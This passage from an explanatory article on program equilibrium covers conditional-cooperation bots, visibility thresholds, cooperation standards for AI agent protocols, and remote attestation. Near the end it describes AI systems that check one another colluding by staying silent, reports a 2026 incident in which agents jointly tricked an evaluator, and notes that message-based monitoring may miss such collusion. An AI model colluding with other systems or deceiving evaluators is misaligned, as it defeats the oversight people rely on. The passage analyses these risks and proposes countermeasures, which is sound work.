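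Visibility is the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes. Eight equally likely programs amount to 3 bits of uncertainty. A visibility of 0.48 leaves about 1.56 bits, which is roughly the uncertainty among three equally likely programs. The researchers varied visibility from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and tried nine levels of caution. At each combination they calculated the equilibria and ran replicator dynamics. The table gives the lowest visibility at which full cooperation is an equilibrium:

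| Caution (α) | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change at the threshold is abrupt. With behavioural signals and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium at a visibility of 0.47 is mutual defection. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium exists, and every simulated population reaches it, although mutual defection remains an equilibrium. At a caution of 1, cooperation requires full visibility, because at any lower level the belief assigns some probability to every program, including DefectBot.

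The programs' definitions explain why two TitForTatBots are in equilibrium at 0.48 but not at 0.47. When the opponent is TitForTatBot, the belief at 0.48 is about 65% TitForTatBot, 11% DupocBot, 11% EBot, 4% CooperateBot, 4% DBot and 4% the other three combined. DupocBot would cooperate with TitForTatBot, CooperateBot and its own copy, which add up to just over 80%, so it cooperates. At 0.47 the total is just under 80%, so DupocBot defects. TitForTatBot still cooperates with DupocBot at 0.47, because its own total is over 90%. Either player could therefore switch to DupocBot and get 4.

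DupocBot does worse here than with full visibility. At a visibility of 0.48, its total for its own copy is only about 73%, so two DupocBots defect against each other. They need a visibility of about 0.58 to cooperate. TitForTatBot accepts more of the library, so it reaches 80% at a lower visibility. It is also safe here from OBot, which exploits TitForTatBot when the code is fully visible. OBot acts so much like DefectBot that TitForTatBot's total for it is only about 75%.

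Below the threshold, the simulated populations end in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges of visibility with behavioural signals. These exceptions occur at a visibility of 0.03 when caution is 0.7, from 0.13 to 0.15 when caution is 0.8, and from 0.34 to 0.37 when caution is 0.9. In these ranges, the populations cycle among CupodBot, DupocBot, EBot and TitForTatBot, and about a fifth of games end in mutual cooperation. The single threshold also depends on the assumption that the undecided proof searches fail. If they succeed, high visibility still leads to full cooperation, but at the higher levels of caution, cooperative equilibria also appear in separate ranges of low visibility.

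These thresholds reflect the rule for adding up probabilities as much as they reflect missing information. In both kinds of signal, the most probable candidate is always the real opponent when visibility is above zero, so a program that acted on that candidate alone would play exactly as if it could read the code. For the same reason, players in the experiment have undetectable deviations only at zero visibility, so the theorem doesn't explain the defection at low visibility. Real signals can be wrong or forged, so outside the experiment the most probable candidate may not be the real opponent.

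Duclaux and colleagues are interested in visibility partly because AI systems whose job is to check one another might collude instead. Mutual cooperation is the outcome to prevent there, and the same thresholds would be a reason to limit what the systems can learn about each other.

### Judging a partner by its past actions

A record of past behaviour is also a partial view of a program. In the model by Heller and Mohlin, each player sees k randomly chosen past actions of the current partner. When k is at least 2, their cooperative equilibrium works as follows:

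- Players cooperate if they see no defections.
- They defect if they see two or more.
- If they see exactly one, they defect with an average probability q.

If q were 0, a player could defect occasionally at almost no risk, because a sample would rarely contain two of his defections. If q were 1, defections would multiply, since each one appears in k later samples on average and would cause a new defection each time.

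With the standing payoffs, q is 1/(3k), or one in six when players see two actions. A player who defects gains 1, but this leads kq later partners to defect on average, and the player loses 3 each time. The gain and the loss balance when kq is 1/3, the same fraction as in the example of testing.

The standing payoffs are the boundary case from the previous section, where cooperation can be an equilibrium but only defection is evolutionarily stable. The result is better if players instead see whether each past game ended in mutual cooperation, or see what both players did. Cooperation is then possible when a lone defector gains less than half of what his victim loses. Here he gains 1 and the victim loses 3, which meets this condition.

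The record that works in every Prisoner's Dilemma shows only what the partner did to opponents who cooperated. It hides defections against defectors, so players can punish a defector without damaging their own record. It therefore supports cooperation in games where a complete record of both players' actions does not. Heller and Mohlin's result shows that more visibility does not always help, although it did in the eight-program experiment, except in the narrow ranges at low levels.

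A record of past behaviour deters defection only if future partners will see the current game. An opponent with a perfect record can defect without losing anything if it expects no further games.

### Setting the caution

A designer can estimate a good value of α by calculating the program's total for a range of known opponents. The value should be above the highest total for any defector and no higher than the lowest total for any partner the designer wants to keep. If no defector's total is more than 70% and every partner's is at least 85%, any value above 0.7 and up to 0.85 separates them. If the totals overlap, no value separates them, and the designer has to accept some exploitation, give up some partners or find a more informative signal.

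Within the gap, a lower caution is usually better. As with any extra condition, raising the caution helps only if it excludes more than twice as many defectors and unconditional cooperators as conditional cooperators. The caution must still be high enough that the program doesn't cooperate when none of the other program's code is visible. With eight equally likely candidates, three of which DupocBot would cooperate with, its total is 37.5% before any signal arrives, so a caution of 0.35 would make it cooperate with everyone at zero visibility.

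Setting α to 1 looks like the safe choice, but unless visibility is perfect, it usually turns a conditional cooperator into DefectBot.

The outcome also depends on the other designer's caution. Suppose two TauDupocBots each have a total of 70% for the other. If both designers chose 0.6, the programs cooperate and get 3 each. If both chose 0.8, they defect and get 1 each. If one chose 0.6 and the other 0.8, the less cautious program gets 0 and the more cautious one gets 4, even though both designers wanted mutual cooperation.

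## Agreeing on a cooperation standard for independently built AI systems

Designers can avoid mismatched tests and settings by agreeing on a standard before they write their programs. This matters most when separate organisations build AI systems that later interact. In his interview with Filan, Oesterheld gives the example of a charity that publishes the source code of the AI system managing its donations. Another donor's system could read that code before committing any money. If the charity publishes nothing about how its system works, the results on program games don't apply.

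### Choosing between two standards

Suppose every program follows one of two incompatible standards, A and B. Each program cooperates with programs that follow its own standard and defects against the rest, so the standards work like two versions of CliqueBot. If a share p of the field follows A, a program that follows A scores 1 + 2p on average and one that follows B scores 3 − 2p, so a designer should choose the more common standard. This is a coordination game, because each player does best by matching the others. If the program will stay in use for years, p should be the share of A-followers that the designer expects it to meet over that time, which may differ from today's share.

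A majority can lock everyone into the worse standard. Suppose programs that follow A sometimes run out of time, so that two of them average 2.6 instead of 3. If a share p of programs follow A, a program that follows A averages 1 + 1.6p, which is better than following B when p is above 56%. At 60%, following A averages 1.96 and following B averages 1.8. New designers therefore keep choosing A until every program averages 2.6 when it could have had 3 under B, and no designer can fix this by switching alone.

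A program that supports both standards cooperates with everyone and gets 3, minus whatever the extra code and computing time cost:

| Share that follows A | Following A | Following B | Supporting both is best if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 80% | 2.6 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 95% | 2.9 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

In general, adding a second standard is worthwhile if the points lost per game by supporting it are less than twice the share of opponents that follow only that standard. This share shrinks as more programs support both standards, so designers stop adding support before every pair can cooperate. If support loses a program 0.1 points per game, they stop when the share falls to 5%.

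Supporting both standards is possible only if one program can pass both tests. In a field of 70% PrudentBots and 30% GuardianBots, the two types defect against each other because they treat CooperateBot differently, so PrudentBot averages 2.4 and GuardianBot 1.6. DupocBot passes both tests and gets 3 with no extra code, provided PrudentBot's proofs fit within its search limit. But if one standard accepts only programs that cooperate with CooperateBot and the other accepts only programs that defect against it, no program can pass both. The same is true if each standard requires its own exact text, or if one requires its followers to defect against any program that supports the other.

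A program that supports both should still check that the opponent will cooperate with it, because passing either standard's test doesn't guarantee this.

### What the designers would have to agree on

The first item is what the actions mean. Suppose two designers both write DupocBot, but one uses 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection, while the other uses the reverse. The first program returns 1 if it can prove that its opponent returns 1. The second returns 0 if it can prove that its opponent returns 0, which makes it CupodBot in the first designer's notation. By the theorem of Duclaux and colleagues on that pairing, if the search limits are equal, the first program returns 0 and the second returns 1. Each program's output is what its own designer meant by defection, so two programs of the same design get a payoff of 1 each.

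Designers also need a default outcome for two programs that recognise each other. Mutual cooperation is the obvious choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma with equal stakes. With unequal stakes, the standard needs a rule for dividing the gains, and designers may disagree about that rule.

A standard can set ranges instead of exact values for the settings of the test that each program applies to its opponent. If it caps ε at 0.05 and PrudentBot's threshold at 0.95, any permitted ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with any permitted PrudentBot. Proof limits should grow with the length of the opponent's code, and all programs should have the same time limit.

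A time limit needs a rule for programs that exceed it. Under the rules used so far, only the unfinished program counts as a defector, so a DupocBot that has correctly proved its opponent's cooperation can still get 0. A standard could instead treat an unfinished game as mutual defection. DupocBot would then get 1, and no opponent could gain by stalling against it. This fits Filan's view that designers should want a program that fails to "fail not so badly".

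Old versions of the standard will stay in use, and a program that accepts them can cooperate with more partners. However, if an old version has a known flaw, an opponent may exploit the flaw by claiming to support only that version. The standard therefore needs a way to withdraw a version, even though this excludes some honest partners that have not upgraded.

Finally, a program that reads its opponent's code needs evidence that the opponent is running that code.

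### What existing agent protocols specify

Two open protocols already connect AI systems built by different organisations. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets AI models use outside tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) lets one AI agent delegate work to another. According to Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026), Google published A2A in April 2025 and IBM merged a rival protocol into it that August. More than 150 organisations support A2A, and one foundation has hosted both A2A and MCP since August 2026.

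Neither was designed for conditional cooperation, but both have features that a cooperation standard could use:

| What designers must agree on | A possible rule | Closest feature of MCP or A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the actions | fixed symbols for C and D, and what each does | A2A: definitions of tasks and messages, and a description of each agent's skills |
| Default outcome | both cooperate | A2A: the first listed connection method that the client supports |
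| Test of the opponent | a proof that it cooperates | both: identity, permissions and declared capabilities |
| Proof and time budgets | a proof limit that grows with the opponent's code | A2A: time limits for delivering notifications |
| Tolerance of versions | a list of accepted versions | both: a version number with each request |
| Fallback on failure | both defect | A2A: named errors and failure states |
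| Evidence about the running code | hardware attestation | A2A: a signature on the agent's description of itself |

Version handling is the most advanced part of the protocols. An A2A agent publishes an "agent card", a file that describes what the agent can do and how to reach it. In Ghumare's example, the card lists each connection method twice, once for version 1.0 and once for version 0.3, so that the agent can support both. If a client's version matches nothing on the card, the agent returns an error. If a request gives no version, the agent treats it as 0.3. This default is convenient for old clients, but a cooperation standard should not copy it, because an opponent could then get the older rules by omitting the version.

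The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project announced a new specification in July (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Each request now carries its protocol version and the client's identity and capabilities. Withdrawn features keep working for at least twelve months. The announcement describes stronger access checks, but no way for one system to make its action depend on another system's code.

A2A goes further and is designed for agents that do not see each other's code. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists "Opaque Execution" as a guiding principle, meaning that agents work together without sharing their plans or how their tools work. The protocol's core operations let a client send messages, follow or cancel tasks, and fetch agent cards, but none lets it submit a decision rule for the other side to inspect.

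This secrecy is reasonable for companies that want to protect their software, but it rules out program equilibrium. An agent's owner can replace the code behind a card without changing the card. Two agents that see only each other's cards cannot detect the change, so by the result in the previous section, mutual defection is their only equilibrium in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Businesses rely on contracts, reputation and repeated dealings instead.

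A signature on the card doesn't change this. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts A2A, the signature covers the card's contents. It shows that nobody has altered the card since the owner signed it, but a signed card can accompany any code.

Both protocols allow extensions, so someone could add conditional commitments without replacing either protocol. With an A2A extension, the agent card might include the cooperation standard the agent follows, the text of the program that makes its decisions, and evidence that this program is running.

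### Official work on standards for agents

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on standards for AI agents. Its *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, from February 2026, promises support for industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. It warns that the field may fragment without confidence in agents and a common way to connect them. Such fragmentation would be the problem of incompatible standards on a larger scale.

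In a NIST draft from the same month, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) propose to apply existing standards to questions such as which agent is acting, for whom, and with what permission. They ask how an agent might convey the intent of its actions, which comes close to a commitment, but they propose no way to make one agent's action conditional on another's. They also limit the project's first phase to agents inside organisations, leaving out the external agents from untrusted sources that a program has to deal with when it meets strangers.

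In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed this with design principles for identifying agents. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, NIST acknowledges that current technology does not yet fully meet all ten. The principles require each agent to have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and to leave a record of its actions that it cannot alter. Such records would help agents judge partners by their past behaviour, since a defector could not easily discard a bad record and start again under a new name. An agent still could not use them to determine what its partner will do in the current game.

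Another of the principles may be more useful for program games. It separates what an agent is permitted to do from what the agent decides to try. A designer could use the same separation to make a commitment readable:

1. A short program, such as DupocBot, reads the other side's short program and returns C or D.
2. A permission system allows the AI model to take only the actions that fit this answer.
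3. The model works out the details within those limits.

The other side then has to prove something about a short program instead of a neural network. This works only if the model cannot get around the permission system.

### Showing that the published code is the code that runs

Remote attestation is the main technical method for linking published code to a running program. It uses a chip with a secret key that the manufacturer built in:

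1. When the program starts, the chip computes its hash, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the program.
2. The other side sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs this number together with the hash.
3. The other side checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the code it has read.

The random number prevents an opponent from reusing an old signature. Unlike the 32-bit checksums described earlier, modern hashes are long enough that nobody can feasibly build a different program with the same hash.

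The hash covers only what the chip measured. If a program loads its instructions from a separate file after it starts, its owner can change its behaviour without changing the hash. The chip must therefore measure every file that can affect the decision, including the model's weights if an AI model makes the decision. The hash is also computed from the machine code, so the other side must be able to compile the published source into exactly the same machine code.

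The owner can also run the right program and ignore its answer, much as CostumeBot runs DupocBot and then defects. To prevent this, the action has to depend on the program's answer. For example, a bank could release a payment only with a signature from a key that exists only inside the attested program.

The remaining weakness is trust in the hardware. The manufacturer could sign false statements, and security researchers have extracted signing keys from commercial chips. In the earlier calculation, a test that caught more than a third of defectors was enough to deter them. That calculation is too optimistic here, because anyone who extracts a valid key can pass every check until the manufacturer revokes it.

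In the NIST draft, Booth and colleagues consider a milder form of attestation that uses SPIFFE, a framework for giving running programs cryptographic identities, and SPIRE, software that checks a program before issuing it an identity. These tools help a service identify the program it is communicating with. A program game also requires that program's code and a reason to believe that it will cooperate.

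### Coordinating without a standard

Zero-shot coordination is the problem of getting a system to work with a partner when the two have agreed on nothing and never trained together. Hengyuan Hu and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, use a game with ten levers. Two players each pull one lever and get a reward only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

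A system that trains with copies of itself will settle on one of the nine better levers. Two systems trained separately then choose the same lever only one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. Since nothing distinguishes the nine levers from each other, the best plan with an unfamiliar partner is to pull the tenth, which scores 0.9 every time. Other-play training finds this plan by randomly relabelling interchangeable options.

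A CliqueBot cooperates only with programs whose text is identical to its own, so designers working independently have to pick the same version of the text, and no version is a better choice than another. If ten versions are equally common, a CliqueBot averages 1.2, given payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. A DupocBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate. This search takes more computation than comparing text, but designers who choose DupocBot don't have to write the same text, so they each get 3 minus a deduction for the computation.

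The lever game is easier than the Prisoner's Dilemma because neither player can gain at the other's expense. Both designers must also see the same options as interchangeable.

In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025), Kunal Jha and colleagues trained systems with a single partner on a huge number of generated coordination problems. These systems worked better with people than systems trained by competing methods, which suggests that varied problems can teach general habits of cooperation. But both partners again had the same goal, unlike in the bargaining games where Stastny and colleagues saw separately trained policies clash.

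### A flaw that every user shares

A common standard gives all its users the same weaknesses. If a standard had copied Critch and colleagues' misprinted condition for CIMCIC, even DefectBot could have exploited every program that followed the standard.

Existing protocols show how such an error could spread. The A2A specification makes one file the authoritative definition of all its data formats and requires developers to generate other versions from it. This keeps the versions consistent, but an error in the file would reach all of them. Developers download MCP's main software kits nearly half a billion times a month. MCP's July specification closes a security hole in how clients obtain permission, but a fix like this protects users only once they have installed it.

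An attacker also gains more from a flaw in a standard when more programs follow that standard. If every other program follows the flawed standard, an attacker gets 4 points per game, compared with 3 for following the standard. If half of them instead follow an incompatible standard without the flaw, the attacker averages 2.5, compared with 2 for following either standard. Keeping the standards incompatible therefore halves the attacker's gain, but it also lowers every honest user's average from 3 points per game to 2, whether or not anyone finds a flaw.

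It is cheaper to let programs differ inside a common standard. The designers can require a certain behaviour towards partners and leave each team to choose its own method. DupocBot, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and ε-grounded FairBot all cooperate with one another, but TwoFaceBot, which cooperates only when another program is simulating it, can exploit only ε-grounded FairBot. If each of the four makes up a quarter of the field, TwoFaceBot averages

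(4 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1.75,

so its author would do better to cooperate and get 3. An attack on one method pays only if more than two thirds of the field uses that method.

Machine-checked proofs, like those that Duclaux and colleagues wrote in Lean, can remove mistakes from the reasoning behind a standard. They don't show that the designers chose the right condition to prove, or that the hardware runs the code it reports.

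### Cooperation against third parties

Cooperation between two systems sometimes harms someone else. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, lists miscoordination, conflict and collusion as the three main ways groups of AI systems can go wrong. A common standard should reduce miscoordination, but it may make collusion easier. For example, two shops' pricing programs could use it to keep prices high at their customers' expense.

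Another case, from the previous section, is AI systems that check each other. In the safety method called debate, for instance, two systems criticise each other's answers so that a human can judge them. If each system would gain by reporting the other, but both would rather neither report than both report, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma where cooperating means staying silent. As motivation, Duclaux and colleagues cite reports on the 2026 OpenAI–Hugging Face incidents, in which AI agents worked together to trick an evaluator and some ended their own runs to get information for others. They find this puzzling and do not claim that the agents cooperated by reading each other's code.

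Raising the reward for being the only system to report does not help against DupocBot, which stays silent only after proving that the other system will stay silent too. A system that switches to reporting, even occasionally, therefore gets at most 1 instead of 3, however large the reward.

The reward can work against ε-grounded FairBot. Suppose a lone report pays T instead of 4, and one system reports at random with probability q. The other system's simulation usually shows silence, so the random reporter averages

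3 + q(T − 6 + 3ε) − q²(1 − ε)(T − 4).

For small q, this is more than 3 if T is above 6 − 3ε, which is 5.97 when ε is 0.01. With a reward of 10, a system that reports 10% of the time averages 3.34, so staying silent is no longer an equilibrium.

To stop two DupocBots from cooperating with each other, the people running the check can give each system a payoff above 3 when both report. They can also hide at least one system's code from the other, which leaves reporting as the only equilibrium. Hiding code conflicts with a standard under which every system publishes and attests its code, so such a standard should exempt systems that check others.

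Official guidance has started to cover how to monitor agents that break their operators' rules. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports on ten voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and evaluation. They recommend that developers watch for unexpected activity, shut down undesired behaviour and confirm that they have contained the agents before letting them resume work. Such monitoring may catch collusion that depends on messages between agents, but it would have more difficulty catching collusion between two DupocBots, which need no messages once each has the other's code.
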